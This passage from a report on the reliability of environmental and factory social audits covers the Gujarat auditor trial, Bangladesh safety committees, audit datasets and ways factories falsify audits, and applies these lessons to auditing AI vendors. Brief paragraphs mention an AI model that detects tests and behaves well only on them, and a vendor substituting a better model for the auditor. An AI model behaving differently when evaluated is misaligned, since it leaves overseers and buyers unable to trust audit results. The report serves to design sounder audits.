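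Several features of Gujarat would be hard to find elsewhere. A second team can measure pollution again, but a worker who was afraid to speak to one auditor may be just as afraid to speak to the next. The board could close a plant, and in the year before the trial it had cut off utilities to about a tenth of the plants. The old system was so bad that almost any real measurement would have improved on it, so the gain would probably be smaller where auditors already do real audits. The trial lasted two years, which may have been too short for plants to learn to corrupt the back-checkers.

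The researchers tentatively estimate the extra cost at about $1,300 per plant and the benefit from cleaner air and water at about $7,300. The costs include only part of what plants spent on cleaning up.

### From trial to rule

In every audit market that Duflo and colleagues knew of in 2013, the audited party hired its own auditor. The leadership of Gujarat's board had approved a change to this arrangement in 2012 and put it into effect in January 2015, according to 3ie (2019), a funder of impact evaluations that had supported the trial. The approved version had random assignment of auditors, a fee set in advance and re-checks by academic auditors. An announcement by the research network J-PAL, *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution*, also describes random assignment and double-checking as requirements.

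In August 2025, India issued national rules for environmental audits, which also assign registered auditors at random, according to Vision IAS's *Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025* (2025). Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* argues that the rules leave gaps in who holds authority and what the public can see, which could undermine the auditors' credibility.

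### Judgement calls by professional auditors

An auditor who invents a pollution reading knows it is false. But many audit findings are matters of judgement, such as whether a vendor's plan for handling complaints is adequate, and an auditor can get these wrong in good faith. Moore and colleagues studied this sincere bias in laboratory work that included an experiment with 139 auditors from one of the Big Four accounting firms.

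Each auditor read the same five cases, which the researchers had written so that accounting rules gave no clear answer. Half the auditors were asked to imagine that the company had hired them, and the other half that they worked for an outside investor considering buying a stake in it. Auditors in the company group approved its accounting 29 percent of the time, compared with 21 percent in the investor group. Auditors also had to say what the correct accounting would be, and the difference between the groups' answers was too small to rule out chance.

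The gap of eight percentage points is modest, but the experiment's conditions discouraged bias. There was no real client, no fees were at stake, and the consent form was headed "Auditor independence and bias". All the participants had recently come from Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that shut down after its conviction for obstructing justice, and several worried about how that reflected on them. Participants' years of experience made no difference to the results.

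Researchers looked for the cause in two further experiments with members of the public. Participants advised either the buyer or the seller of an invented company, then privately estimated its value. They earned extra pay if their estimate was close to an expert panel's figure of $14 million. In one experiment, the sellers' advisers put the value at $17.6 million on average and the buyers' advisers at $9.8 million. Advisers on a fixed fee were also biased, and changing how advisers were paid had no significant effect on their private estimates. The buyers' advisers thought their role had lowered their estimates by about $130,000, but their average estimate was $4.2 million below the experts' figure.

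These results count against relying on a flat fee alone. The advisers on fixed pay gained nothing by favouring their side, yet their judgements of the company were still biased towards that side. The Gujarat reform went further, because the plant was no longer the auditor's client. The accuracy bonus may also work less well for judgements than for pollution readings, since the laboratory advisers had one and stayed biased.

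### Buyers who enforce a safety law

Unlike the Gujarat plants, which answered to a regulator, clothing factories often answer mainly to their customers. After the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh collapsed in 2013 and killed 1,134 people, the government required factories with 50 or more workers to have a safety committee of workers and managers, but did little to enforce the rule. The Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety, a group of 29 mostly North American companies including Walmart, Target and Gap, decided to enforce it on its members' suppliers. *Multinational Enforcement of Labor Law* (Boudreau, 2024) tested whether the Alliance's enforcement worked.

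The Alliance trained four members of each committee for two days, approved a plan of required activities and monitored the factory for six months. After each activity the factory had to email evidence within two or three days, and the Alliance followed up with calls and some visits. A factory that repeatedly failed to send evidence risked suspension by every member of the group. The threat was credible because the Alliance, which had 600 to 700 supplier factories at any time, suspended 179 during its existence.

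The Alliance was introducing the programme in stages, so Boudreau could choose at random which factories went first. The trial covered 84 factories, 41 in the programme and 43 waiting for it, with nearly 92,000 workers in total. Research staff spent three full days at each factory over about ten months, interviewing workers, reading records and, on the later visits, inspecting the production floor.

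By the second visit, 56 percent of the committees in the programme had carried out a risk assessment, compared with 15 percent of those outside it. An overall index of compliance with the law rose by 0.22 standard deviations, and an index of safety conditions and awareness rose by about 0.16. Boudreau found no sign that wages, employment or productivity suffered. But the programme did not speed up expensive building repairs, and nearly all the improvement in compliance came from factories that were already better managed.

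Three to four months after the intensive monitoring ended, the full gain in compliance remained, but the gain in safety had shrunk by about half and was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero.

At the 62 factories with usable records, about 15 percent fewer workers visited the medical clinic. But officially recorded injuries rose slightly, possibly by chance. Boudreau attributes the difference to stronger committees, which make workers more willing to report minor injuries. A brand that ranked its suppliers by recorded injuries could therefore penalise factories where workers feel free to report them.

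The research visits also checked the Alliance's own records. At 13 of the 36 factories in the programme, those records wrongly showed that the committee had done a risk assessment. In a couple of cases the factory had falsified the record, and in a few others managers had done the assessment without the committee. The Alliance recorded these false passes even though it did not depend on the factories for fees and could take away their orders. Much of its evidence arrived by email, which probably explains the errors. A bank that asks its AI vendor to upload proof of a bias review is in much the same position.

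### What a back-check would require for AI

A back-check on an AI audit would need a second team that neither the vendor nor the first auditor chose. Gujarat's engineering colleges are a good model, because they had the skills for the work and could not compete for it. A university group or a government institute could back-check AI audits, as long as it did not also sell audits to the vendors. The first auditor should know that a back-check is possible but not which audits will get one.

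Both teams would have to test the same version of the product, with the same model, instructions, filters, connected tools and settings, since changing any of them can alter the results. The vendor could deposit a complete copy with a third party on the day of the first audit, or use technical attestation to prove that both teams tested the same software. Otherwise the vendor or the auditor could blame any discrepancy on an update.

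Even on an identical copy, many AI systems give different answers to the same question, so the teams would need enough tests to tell a false report from chance. If each team runs n tests on a system with a true failure rate f, the gap between their results will typically be about

√(2 × f × (1 − f) / n)

Suppose the auditor reports failures in 1 percent of tests and the second team finds them in 3 percent. If each ran 100 tests, chance alone would typically produce a gap of about 2 percentage points, so the discrepancy means little. If each ran 2,000 tests, the typical gap from chance would be less than half a point, and the auditor should explain the difference.

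The second team should rerun the auditor's tests and then add new ones of the same kind. If the rerun gives different results, the auditor probably misreported or made a mistake. If the results match but the product does worse on the new tests, the vendor may have tuned it to the questions the vendor expected. Neither comparison would catch a model that detects both sets of tests and behaves well on them, because both teams would reach the same wrong conclusion.

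Someone must also act on the result of a back-check. In Gujarat, the researchers could cut an inaccurate auditor's pay and the board could revoke its certification. A back-check that only the vendor sees would give the auditor little reason to change.

All of this works only for properties that two teams can measure in the same way, such as how often a hiring program selects men and women, or how often a chatbot gives instructions for making a weapon. Whether a vendor manages its risks responsibly can't be measured this way, but an oversight body could adapt the accounting experiment to study auditors' judgments about it. The body could give the same vendor's file to two randomly chosen groups of auditors, tell one group that the vendor is the client and the other that a buyer is, and compare how often each approves. The comparison could show how much the choice of client affected the auditors'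 decisions, though not which auditors were right about the vendor.

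## What thousands of factory audit records show

The trials in Gujarat and Bangladesh covered fewer than 500 sites each. Auditing firms and brands hold records on many thousands of factories, and a few have let researchers analyse those records. The records come from ordinary commercial audits, so they are closer than the trials to what most buyers get, but they contain only what auditors wrote down.

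### Separating the auditor from the factory

Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, analysed 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries. One of the world's largest social auditing firms carried out the audits between 2004 and 2009 and supplied the records on condition that the researchers did not name it. Seventy percent of the audits took place in China, and clothing was the most common product. The auditors answered a common set of yes-or-no questions about matters such as child labour, pay, working hours and fire safety. The average audit recorded 6.5 violations.

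That number depends on the auditor as well as the factory. If a factory has T violations and the auditor finds and reports a fraction d of them, the number in the report is

V = d × T

An auditor who reports 60 percent of the violations at a factory with 10 will record six, and so will an auditor who reports 30 percent at a factory with 20. A brand that favours suppliers with few recorded violations may therefore be rewarding lenient auditing.

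Short and colleagues dealt with this by comparing different audits of the same factory. T depends heavily on a factory's size, industry and country, but these seldom change between visits, so they have little effect on the comparison. They also adjusted for the year, for how many times the firm had audited the factory before, and for whether the visit was a follow-up, which tends to cover only earlier problems. The remaining differences mostly reflect d, provided the firm did not send its strictest auditors where it expected the most problems. Managers at the firm said they chose auditors by language and availability and made sure that each team had a qualified leader.

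| Feature of the audit | Effect on recorded violations |
|---|---|
| The supplier or its agent pays, instead of the buyer | 8% fewer |
| Someone on the team has audited the factory before | 4% fewer |
| The team is all women, instead of all men | 6% more |
| The team is mixed, instead of all men | 7% more |
| The best-trained member has taken one more course in auditing skills | 2% more |
| The longest-serving member has six years at the firm, instead of two | 9% more |
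| The visit is unannounced | 3% more, possibly by chance |

Training in practical skills, such as spotting a manipulated payroll, made a difference, but the researchers detected no effect from a graduate degree. In interviews, auditors suggested that all-male teams record less because most factory workers in these industries are women, who talk more openly to other women.

Some of these estimates are firmer than others. When the researchers left out each factory's first audit, the effects of training and of a returning auditor shrank and were no longer distinguishable from chance. The effect of supplier payment rose slightly, to 9 percent. The effect of surprise also grew, with auditors recording about 8 percent more violations on unannounced visits than on announced ones. This may be because managers who have been through one audit know what to tidy up before the next.

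In *Monitoring the Monitors*, Short, Toffel and Hugill treat the payment result as support for the view that organisations should not pay their own auditors. But the 8 percent difference looks small beside the effect of the Gujarat reform, which cut false reports of compliance by about 80 percent. One likely reason is that these suppliers paid for the audits but controlled little else. Buyers nearly always decided which factories to audit and who would pay, and every audit came from the same firm. The comparison therefore leaves out any factory that sought a more lenient firm, and 8 percent is closer to the effect of payment alone.

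By the study's estimates, these effects combined would lead an all-male team with a returning member, paid by the supplier, to record about 18 percent fewer violations than a mixed-gender team with no returning members, paid by the buyer. The difference is roughly one violation per audit, which could be an unmarked aisle or a locked exit.

### Falling counts and what they mean

In these records, factories averaged 9.1 violations at their first audit and 4.4 at their sixth or later. Part of this drop comes from follow-up visits, which have a narrower scope and record about 30 percent fewer violations. After adjusting for that and comparing each factory with itself, Short and colleagues estimated that auditors recorded 2.8 fewer violations at a fourth audit than at a first. This remaining drop could mean that factories fixed their problems, which would lower T, or that they learned what auditors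 look for, which would lower d.

Nike's records offer a partial check, because the company assessed its suppliers in two ways. Locke, Qin and Brause (2006) obtained both sets of results for *Does Monitoring Improve Labor Standards?* In one, Nike's own compliance staff carried out an announced audit that took about 48 hours over several days and scored a factory from 0 to 100 on more than 80 items. The 575 factories with at least one such audit averaged 65, with scores from about 20 to 90. At the 117 factories that had a second audit, the average rose from 64 to 70.

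Nike's local compliance managers also graded each factory from A to D, using everything they knew from audits and visits. Of 763 factories with more than one grade, 42 percent ended with the grade they started with, 36 percent with a lower one and 22 percent with a higher one. Although the scores suggest progress, the grades suggest that conditions at most factories stayed the same or got worse.

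Interviews with Nike's staff suggested that the long audit relied heavily on documents, which suppliers were learning to prepare, perhaps while also coaching their workers. The local managers graded what they saw on the factory floor. This is a plausible explanation for the disagreement, but it is hard to prove. Nike was also becoming more demanding over these years, so some factories may have got a lower grade for the same conditions. The two groups of factories also differed, since Nike was more likely to repeat the long audit at its strategic partners. A rising audit score is weak evidence of better conditions when people who know the factory disagree with it.

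Factories with similar audit scores can also have very different working conditions. *Improving Work Conditions in a Global Supply Chain* compared two unionised Mexican factories that made T-shirts for Nike and had received very similar scores in a Nike audit, and found on closer examination that their working conditions differed.

### When factories do improve

Audits have helped in some settings, but researchers disagree about why. Some think most violations come from poor management, so auditors should act as advisers. Matthew Amengual, Richard Locke and Akshay Mangla argued for this approach in a study that Harvard Business School's *Virtue Out of Necessity?* summarises. They recommended that buyers work with suppliers to find the causes of violations instead of threatening to leave.

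Some audit records support them. In a separate paper, Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016) found that suppliers improved more when the buyer's programme signalled cooperation, especially if the auditors were also highly trained. They measured cooperation by whether the buyer had announced the previous audit. Among 4,940 suppliers, recorded violations fell by an average of 22 percent from one audit to the next. They fell by 23 percent after an announced audit and by 19 percent after an unannounced one. That gap is small, and buyers who announce their audits may treat suppliers differently in other ways.

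Amengual later tested the cooperative approach with better data, and it did badly. In *Cooperation and Punishment in Regulating Labor Standards*, Amengual and Distelhorst (2020) used ten years of records from more than 1,000 factories that supplied the clothing retailer Gap. They compared factories that scored just below Gap's pass mark with those just above it. These factories should be much alike, so any later difference between the two groups probably comes from the failing grade itself.

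Until mid-2016, Gap sent factories that failed an audit a notice of its displeasure and gave them extra help fixing their violations. A failing grade had almost no effect on later compliance. Gap then began warning these factories that they could lose its business, and it dropped more of those that kept failing. Under this policy, a failing grade improved later compliance by 0.8 standard deviations and cut the chance of failing again by 22 percentage points. Suppliers with a long history with Gap responded more strongly than newer ones, but only after Gap introduced the threat.

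This is the best evidence in the audit records that auditing can change a factory. It fits the Bangladesh trial, where factories faced suspension by every member of the buyers' alliance. But it seems to conflict with Plambeck and Taylor's model, in which penalties can lead suppliers to hide more problems and repair fewer. To check whether factories were just hiding problems, Amengual and Distelhorst looked at separate data from Better Work, a programme run by two international agencies that audits and advises factories, and found the improvement there too. Some factories may have fooled both sets of inspectors, but that is unlikely to explain such a large effect. The result applies only to factories near the pass mark, and a factory far below it might find hiding problems cheaper than repairing them.

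A software buyer that sends a failing vendor a list of recommendations and renews the contract anyway is following Gap's earlier policy.

A member of a team that evaluated Better Work in seven countries wrote for the Council on Foreign Relations that auditing alone improved workers' lives, and that it improved them more when combined with training for supervisors and workers. But Better Work's staff also advise the factories they audit, so its results may be weak evidence about ordinary commercial audits.

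Conditions outside the audit matter at least as much as its design. Short and colleagues found that suppliers improved more where journalists and campaigners were likely to expose them. They estimated that going from conditions like Vietnam's to conditions like those in the Philippines would raise the average improvement from 22 percent to about 33 percent. Toffel, Short and Ouellet found that codes of conduct work best in countries with binding legal commitments to workers' rights, a free press and active campaign groups.

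*Coupling Labor Codes of Conduct and Supplier Labor Practices*, which used audits of 3,276 suppliers in 55 countries, found that labour practices matched the code of conduct more closely at factories with a union or a certified management system, and less closely at those with strong productivity incentives. The certification result is mildly encouraging for ISO/IEC 42001, which is also a management-system standard, though well-run factories may simply be more likely to seek certification.

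Nike's suppliers improved on wages and hours when they changed how they made clothes. Locke and colleagues had noticed that factories scored higher if Nike's production and quality staff visited often, even when visits by compliance staff were excluded. Some of these factories were adopting lean manufacturing, which trains workers to do more tasks and to stop the line when they see a defect. Better scheduling reduced the need for overtime, and managers became wary of losing workers they had paid to train. *Does Lean Improve Labor Standards?* (2017) tested the idea at more than 300 factories in 11 countries. Adopting lean methods was associated with a 15-percentage-point drop in noncompliance, mostly on wages and hours, but had no effect on health and safety.

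Harvard Business School's *Manage the Suppliers That Could Harm Your Brand*, which draws on a decade of work by Short and Toffel, recommends unannounced visits for an accurate picture of a factory, but it also lists announced visits by highly trained auditors among the predictors of improvement. A buyer choosing between suppliers needs the accurate picture, while one committed to a single supplier may care more about improvement.

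### Checklist compliance

Under the 2016 study's safety category, a factory can improve its score while a serious danger remains. Seven of the category's 28 yes-or-no items covered emergency preparation, including a blocked or locked exit, inadequate first-aid supplies, unmarked aisles and the lack of an evacuation plan. Suppose a factory fails on all four. Its owner buys bandages, paints lines on the floor and prints a plan, but keeps the exit locked. Three of the four violations disappear from the report, and workers still can't use that exit in a fire.

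This is checklist compliance, in which a factory meets the items an audit checks while the conditions those items are meant to reflect stay the same. In their fieldwork, Locke and colleagues found that some brands' guides specified different exact positions for fire extinguishers, so suppliers moved the extinguishers to suit whichever brand's auditor was coming.

Kuruvilla, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Field opacity and practice-outcome decoupling*, studied the same problem on a larger scale, with data from a global clothing supplier and a global retailer of home products. "Decoupling" means that companies carry out a practice, here auditing and scoring factories, without producing the intended results for workers. According to Harvard Business School's summary of the study, buyers' audit scores did not improve Chinese factories' compliance on wages, hours, overtime pay or social security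 contributions. Compliance also did not improve when the buyer took a larger share of the factory's output or had bought from it for longer.

Kuruvilla attributes the decoupling to opacity, and a US Bureau of Labor Statistics review of his later book lists three sources of that opacity. Buyers can't see how a factory behaves between visits. Practices vary widely between factories. And nobody can be sure which practice leads to which result for workers, so a buyer may enforce a rule strictly without helping workers.

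These studies suggest that factories improve things an auditor can see, such as fire extinguishers and posted notices, more readily than wages, hours or the freedom to join a union. The evidence is indirect, because it comes from comparing different datasets instead of following each item over time. Some researchers, though, credit codes of conduct with shorter working hours. The gap is probably widest for union rights. The 2016 study left these out of its count because auditors interpreted them differently from country to country, so the numbers would not have been comparable. An item left out for this reason has no effect on a supplier's score.

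Cost explains much of the rest. A factory buys an extinguisher once, but raising the pay of 800 workers by $10 a month costs $96,000 a year. Overtime often depends on the customer's deadlines, which the factory does not control. Countable items are also easier for the auditor, who can confirm in a few seconds that a notice is on the wall and defend the finding if the factory objects. Whether workers feel free to organise is a judgement that a paying client can dispute. Brands also have reason to prefer countable items, since they need to compare thousands of factories and ticks are easy to add up.

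AI audits contain many items that invite the same response:

- The vendor has a policy on responsible AI.
- It has named someone to be responsible for the policy.
- Staff have completed a training course.
- A risk assessment is on file.
- The vendor has tested the product for bias.

A vendor can satisfy all five without changing how its product behaves. That includes the last, because a vendor can run a test and ignore a bad result. A buyer learns more by asking what the test found and what the vendor changed because of it, which the vendor can't answer with a template written in advance. If a vendor's tests have never led to a change, either its product is unusually good or its tests are weak.

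### Problems that no auditor recorded

All of these studies rely on what auditors recorded. If a factory shows forged time cards and the auditor believes them, the audit is recorded as clean, and a larger sample will only include more of these errors. The records also omit workshops that a supplier used without telling the buyer. The 2016 study excludes factories that had only one audit, some of which buyers may have dropped for bad conditions.

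Comparing auditors with one another shows which are stricter, but not how many violations the strictest miss. An 8 percent drop in recorded violations could mean that auditors reported 83 percent of the actual violations instead of 90 percent, or 18 percent instead of 20. A clean report is good evidence of a clean factory in the first case and nearly worthless in the second. The Gujarat researchers could tell the difference only because a second team repeated the measurements.

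A buyer could roughly estimate how many violations auditors miss by sending two teams to the same factory in the same week, without letting them confer. Suppose one team reports six violations, the other reports five, and three appear on both lists. The second team found three of the first team's six, so it probably finds about half of all violations. If its five are about half, the total is about 10. The teams found eight between them, which leaves about two that neither found. Two teams testing the same version of an AI system for flaws could use the same method. The estimate will be too low if some problems are harder for everyone to find, and it leaves out anything that neither team had a chance of finding, such as a well-forged payroll or a kind of request that nobody thought to test.

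## How factories and auditors falsify social audits

A well-forged payroll looks like any other in an audit database, so investigators have had to learn about forgeries from people who were in the building. Transparentem, a nonprofit that investigates supply chains, has interviewed hundreds of garment workers since 2016, always away from the workplace and without their employer's knowledge. Its report *Hidden Harm* (2021) draws on some of those interviews and covers nearly 20 garment factories and spinning mills in India, Malaysia and Myanmar. Human Rights Watch interviewed 20 current or former auditors and 23 representatives of suppliers and brands, most of them under pseudonyms. *Checking Boxes, Cheating Workers* (Canning, 2025) compares auditing firms' conclusions in three disputes over unpaid wages with what workers and independent investigators had reported.

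These sources are much better evidence of how people deceive auditors than of how often they do it. Investigators choose sites where they suspect abuse, so their results can't show how common deception is across the industry. Transparentem found some form of audit deception at most of the sites it investigated, but it did not ask every worker about audits, and some workers had not seen what their colleagues described. Canning wrote for Partners for Dignity and Rights, which campaigns for binding agreements on workers' rights.

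### What factories hide

At almost every site that Transparentem investigated in India and Myanmar, workers said managers hid young workers or sent them home when auditors came. Both countries let adolescents work under limits on hours and night shifts, and many of those interviewed worked beyond those limits. At one Indian mill, several workers said managers locked everyone under 18 in a room for the whole visit. One of those workers was 14, according to her identity card. At a factory in Myanmar, young workers who lived too far away to go home waited in the shade of container trucks on the street. Another young worker there said her manager kept her on night shifts because auditors came by day.

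Some factories hid workers' ages with false documents. At one Indian site that used medical certificates as proof of age, all but one of the workers interviewed were one to four years younger than their certificates stated. The company denied trying to mislead auditors.

After Transparentem reported its findings, buyers ordered new audits of every factory in Myanmar and of all but one of the manufacturing groups in India. The auditors in Myanmar found nobody under 18. Yet one company told Transparentem that a section of one factory had "probably" employed casual workers as young as 15 before its audit. In India, the auditors found no young people working excessive hours, but they found weak age checks, and one manufacturer agreed to move some workers under 18 to lighter duties. The factories may have dismissed their youngest workers by then or hidden them again, and a clean audit can't show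 which.

Workers often help with the deception because they expect to lose their jobs if the factory loses its orders. Managers encourage this belief, and some pay for good answers. A few workers in Myanmar said their factory gave people 10,000 to 30,000 kyat (about $7 to $20) for performing well in front of auditors. That was two to six times the daily minimum wage. Private interviews, one of the main safeguards in a SMETA audit, keep workers from being overheard but don't address their fear that an honest answer will close the factory.

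Some factories hide wages and hours by keeping two sets of records. At one Indian manufacturer, an audit that followed Transparentem's investigation uncovered a second set that had kept workers' real hours from earlier auditors. The manufacturer said it kept two sets in case its attendance system failed, and agreed to change the procedure. The auditor caught the problem only after outsiders had told the buyers that something was wrong.

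Factories also deceive auditors with physical evidence. At a factory in Malaysia, migrant workers had keys to the lockers that held their passports, and managers could show the keys to auditors. Several workers said that a guard blocked their access to the lockers and that they needed supervisors' signatures to get in. The manufacturer denied this, and a local organisation hired by one of its buyers found no deception. Transparentem then interviewed more workers, who still said they couldn't get their passports freely. In 2018, the Guardian had described a similar scheme at Top Glove, a Malaysian rubber glove maker, where 28 social audits in two years had failed to resolve the problem. Top Glove denied withholding passports.

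Sometimes recruiters deceive the factory too. The owner of two Malaysian factories wanted proof that nobody had charged its Bangladeshi workers for their jobs, and asked for videotaped interviews before they travelled. Nearly all the Bangladeshi workers later interviewed said recruiters had forced them to lie on camera, so the videos could have misled an auditor as well. One worker had already paid an agent about $1,650 when he declared on video that he had paid nothing. He said the agents had threatened to cancel the flight of anyone who refused. The factory then deducted the official cost of recruitment from workers' wages, so some may have paid twice.

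Factories that lack the skill to falsify an audit can hire consultants to help. *Audits aimed at flagging labor abuses are designed to fail, investigation finds*, by ICIJ, an international network of journalists, describes coaching firms in China that promised a "100%" pass rate, in some cases by falsifying wage and overtime records. Transparentem cites reports of consultants who created documents for whole teams of nonexistent workers. Some consultants took auditors to a "show factory" instead of the one they had come to inspect. A software vendor can make a similar switch more cheaply, by connecting the auditor to a better model than the one its customers use.

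### What auditors leave out

A factory doesn't need to hide things from an auditor who cooperates with it. *Thailand's auditing industry fails to protect migrant workers* (Duncan, 2025) quotes a Burmese worker who said her factory chose which workers would be interviewed and exchanged rehearsed questions and answers with the auditing company. This is one anonymous account, but if it is accurate, the auditing company helped script the interviews.

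The auditors who spoke to Human Rights Watch described more ordinary pressures. One auditor in India found many violations at a plastics factory, involving toilets, hours and wages. The management offered him about 100,000 rupees ($1,210) for a consulting job it called a "continuous compliance special arrangement". He understood this as a request to get the factory a certificate, and refused. The owner of an auditing firm said that some competitors charge little for the audit, then offer at the closing meeting to fix the problems for a fee and come back for another audit. This involves no bribe, but the auditor ends up checking their own firm's work.

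An auditor's superiors can also keep findings out of the report. An auditor in Myanmar sent her supervisor a report with more than 20 findings, and it came back with nine. The supervisor explained that the brand, which was paying for the audit, wanted the factory to pass. He later told her to mention serious violations to factories informally and leave them out of the report. She eventually resigned. In another audit paid for by a brand, an auditor found that a factory in Thailand was testing workers for pregnancy, and the lead auditor told him to put this in an email instead of the report.

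These cases complicate the finding by Short and colleagues that auditors record fewer violations when the supplier pays. Several auditors told Human Rights Watch that suppliers put more pressure on them than brands do. But one reviewer who was trying to please a brand removed more than half the findings in a report. If an auditing firm stores only final reports, a researcher who analysed its data would see nine violations and not know that an auditor had found 20.

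Canning alleges that the auditing firm Intertek produced three different versions of one audit of V.K. Garment, a factory in Thailand, that suited its client. She also accuses Intertek of breaching workers' confidentiality and of apparently trying to discredit one worker's testimony. These are allegations in a dispute that was still before the British courts when she wrote in June 2025. The documents became available only because workers had sued, first in Thailand and then in the United Kingdom. An ordinary buyer would receive one version and have no reason to suspect there were others.

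Some auditors' conclusions are harder to classify as honest or dishonest. In 2021 the Worker Rights Consortium, which investigates factories without payment from suppliers or brands, reported on Hong Seng Knitting, a Thai factory that supplied Nike. It found that the factory had deprived more than 3,300 workers of nearly $600,000, or about $180 each, by pressing them to take "voluntary" unpaid leave, according to SOMO, a Dutch organisation that studies multinational companies. Canning writes that the Thai labour authorities confirmed the workers' complaints. Nike then turned to the auditing firm ELEVATE, and later to a law firm. ELEVATE concluded that the workers had given up their pay freely. Neither firm published its report.

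An auditor looking at a signed leave form has to judge whether a migrant worker could safely have refused to sign it. As in the laboratory experiments on accountants, the auditor can sincerely reach the answer the client prefers. Canning thinks it defies common sense that people living paycheck to paycheck would give money back. Her argument is stronger, especially since a public authority had already sided with the workers.

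### What buyers would rather not know

Buyers seldom forge anything, but they can get an unreliable audit by paying for too little auditing. This happened at a factory with between 1,500 and 2,000 workers that several companies audited after a Transparentem investigation. One company's team interviewed 135 workers in four hours and found no major issues. Even ten interviewers working without a break could have spent only about 18 minutes alone with each worker. A group of other companies hired a consultancy that interviewed 210 workers over two and a half days and found several major problems. The teams also differed in skill, so the extra time may not fully explain the different findings, but a buyer with only the first report would have thought the factory had no major issues.

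Serious investigations take far longer than a routine audit. An auditing expert told Human Rights Watch about one that took 100 staff days, covered several factories and dormitories, and found several thousand undocumented or irregular workers. The expert said companies commission this kind of work only when a scandal reaches the front page or the United States threatens an import ban. Another expert visited a supplier in Thailand that used 21 labour brokers, each with its own ways of charging workers, and said two people could not work out all those arrangements in a day or two.

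Interviewing workers off-site is an obvious remedy for coaching, but it adds time and cost. In a 2020 survey of 250 fashion brands, only 10 percent reported that their audits included off-site interviews.

Some buyers go further and punish auditors for reporting violations. An auditor in Indonesia failed a factory that was paying less than the minimum wage and hiding its working hours. He later learned that the brand had hired a different auditing firm. He thought this was retaliation, and estimated that his firm had faced it in about 20 percent of the cases he had worked on. Brands may have had other reasons to switch that he might not have known about. Still, an auditing firm that expects to lose clients over honest reports has a strong reason to soften them.

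Audits also tend to leave out the buyer's part in causing violations. The auditor in Myanmar whose findings had shrunk to nine came across factories where employees worked excessive overtime because a brand would not change its delivery dates. She tried to add a few lines about this under "Observations", but her supervisor deleted them as outside the scope, so the factory would have had to answer for overtime caused by the brand's schedule.

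The people at a brand who read audits often have little say over orders. Riles (2021), in *Why do labor standards in global supply chains fail to improve?*, a review of a book by the Cornell labour scholar Sarosh Kuruvilla, notes that compliance departments tend to lack money and work apart from the staff who choose suppliers. Similarly, when a company buys software, its risk team may read the vendor's audit report after another department has signed the contract.

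### How common unreliable records are

The most widely quoted estimate comes from Kuruvilla's team, which examined 40,458 factory audits conducted over seven years. About 45 percent relied on false or unreliable information, according to The Conversation's *Why apparel brands' efforts to police their supply chains aren't working*. The share was more than half in China and India, where 31,652 of the audits took place, so it must have averaged less than 30 percent in the remaining countries. The 45 percent figure is therefore not a reliable estimate for a factory in, say, Vietnam.

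Other reports of the research give different numbers. Toronto Star's *Inspections were designed to help, but garment workers' plight 'worse than ever'* puts the share of unreliable audits at 41 percent for clothing factories in 12 countries between 2011 and 2017, and above 50 percent in Ethiopia as well as China and India. ICIJ reports that almost a third of the audits were falsified. "Falsified" may be a narrower category than "unreliable", which could explain the lower figure.

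The data came from an unnamed auditing company, and none of these articles explains how anyone decided that a record was unreliable. The estimate could be too high if it includes careless bookkeeping, or too low because a good forgery looks reliable. The unreliable audits showed shorter working weeks and much better compliance with wage laws than the reliable ones. Careless errors should sometimes make factories look worse too, so this pattern suggests that carelessness is not the main cause. The articles give a single figure for the whole period, so they can't show whether the problem was growing.

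Transparentem collected several smaller estimates, which count different things.

| Who was asked or checked | Share | What the share measures |
|---|---|---|
| Suppliers audited by the Fair Labor Association, 2010 | 40% | Presented fake wage records |
| 203 auditors in 16 countries, 2018 | 40% | Had met workers who seemed coached |
| Workers at 18 garment factories in Myanmar, 2016 | 20% | Said someone had told them to hide children during inspections |

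Only the first row is close to a rate of falsification, and it leaves out fakes that auditors missed. An auditor who had met just one coached worker in a ten-year career could still answer yes to the survey in the second row.

ELEVATE, which audits factories, also surveys workers directly on their phones. In Bangladesh, 30 percent of respondents said they had experienced or witnessed sexual harassment. Over the same period, cases of inhumane treatment, a category that also includes verbal and physical abuse, came to 0.18 percent in the firm's audits. In India, 28 percent of workers reported experiencing harassment, while 0.8 percent of audits found inhumane treatment. Workers who answer such a survey may not be typical, and the survey percentages count workers while the audit percentages count audit results, but neither problem comes close to explaining gaps this large. An audit can miss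 harassment even when no documents are forged, if workers won't describe it to a stranger in a 15-minute interview at the factory.

Deception also happens outside Asia, and American regulators have few people to look for it. In 2023 the United States had 810 labour investigators for 165 million workers, or about one for every 200,000, according to Partners for Dignity and Rights' *Checking Boxes, Cheating Workers* (2025). The group expects cuts to public enforcement to create more work for private auditors.

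### The industry's response

The auditing firm ELEVATE said in 2019 that social audits are "not designed to capture" violations such as forced labour and harassment. Impactt, another auditing firm, said standard samples of workers are typically too small to detect recruitment fees.

Guidance from the Association of Professional Social Compliance Auditors (APSCA) calls for at least one auditor-day at a site with fewer than about 100 workers and two or more at larger ones, and it does not count a remote audit as a full social audit. This should prevent the most hurried inspections if firms follow it. But under the guidance clients still choose their auditors, and two days would not have been enough for the factory with 21 labour brokers. Canning also notes that social auditors still have no single required credential, whereas an accountant who audits a listed American company must be licensed.

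Unannounced visits have the best evidence behind them. In a study by Short and colleagues, auditors recorded more violations when they returned to a factory without warning. A surprise visit gives managers less time to coach workers or unlock doors. It is less effective against forged identity cards, which can be prepared in advance, or against managers who put adolescents on the night shift. Transparentem recommends visiting at night and on weekends, when forced overtime and illegally employed young workers are easier to find. To detect false cards, it suggests asking workers when they left school or how old their siblings are.

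Phone surveys let workers report problems without a manager seeing who spoke to the auditor. They look promising for detecting harassment, which audits almost never find. But factories could coach workers for the surveys too, particularly if orders came to depend on the scores. Surveys are probably most useful for deciding which factories need a longer investigation.

Publishing audit reports has made the least progress. As of 2022, according to Human Rights Watch, SA8000 published the names of certified factories and their certifiers but not the reports, while the amfori and Sedex programmes published neither reports nor factory names. One auditing expert said that having to publish every report would "definitely change our behaviour", because the firm would spend more time checking its information. Publication would also let workers point out errors. For example, a union could quickly correct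 a false claim that its factory gave every worker free access to their passport.

There is little sign so far that these measures have made deception rare. Transparentem says on its current *Audit Deception* page that the problem still arises regularly in its projects. But it picks sites where it expects trouble, so its experience can't show whether fraud has fallen across the industry. A buyer could test this by running back-checks like Gujarat's, with off-site interviews, at a random sample of factories each year and seeing whether the gap between the auditors' and back-checkers' findings shrinks.

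## Factory disasters after a passed audit or certificate

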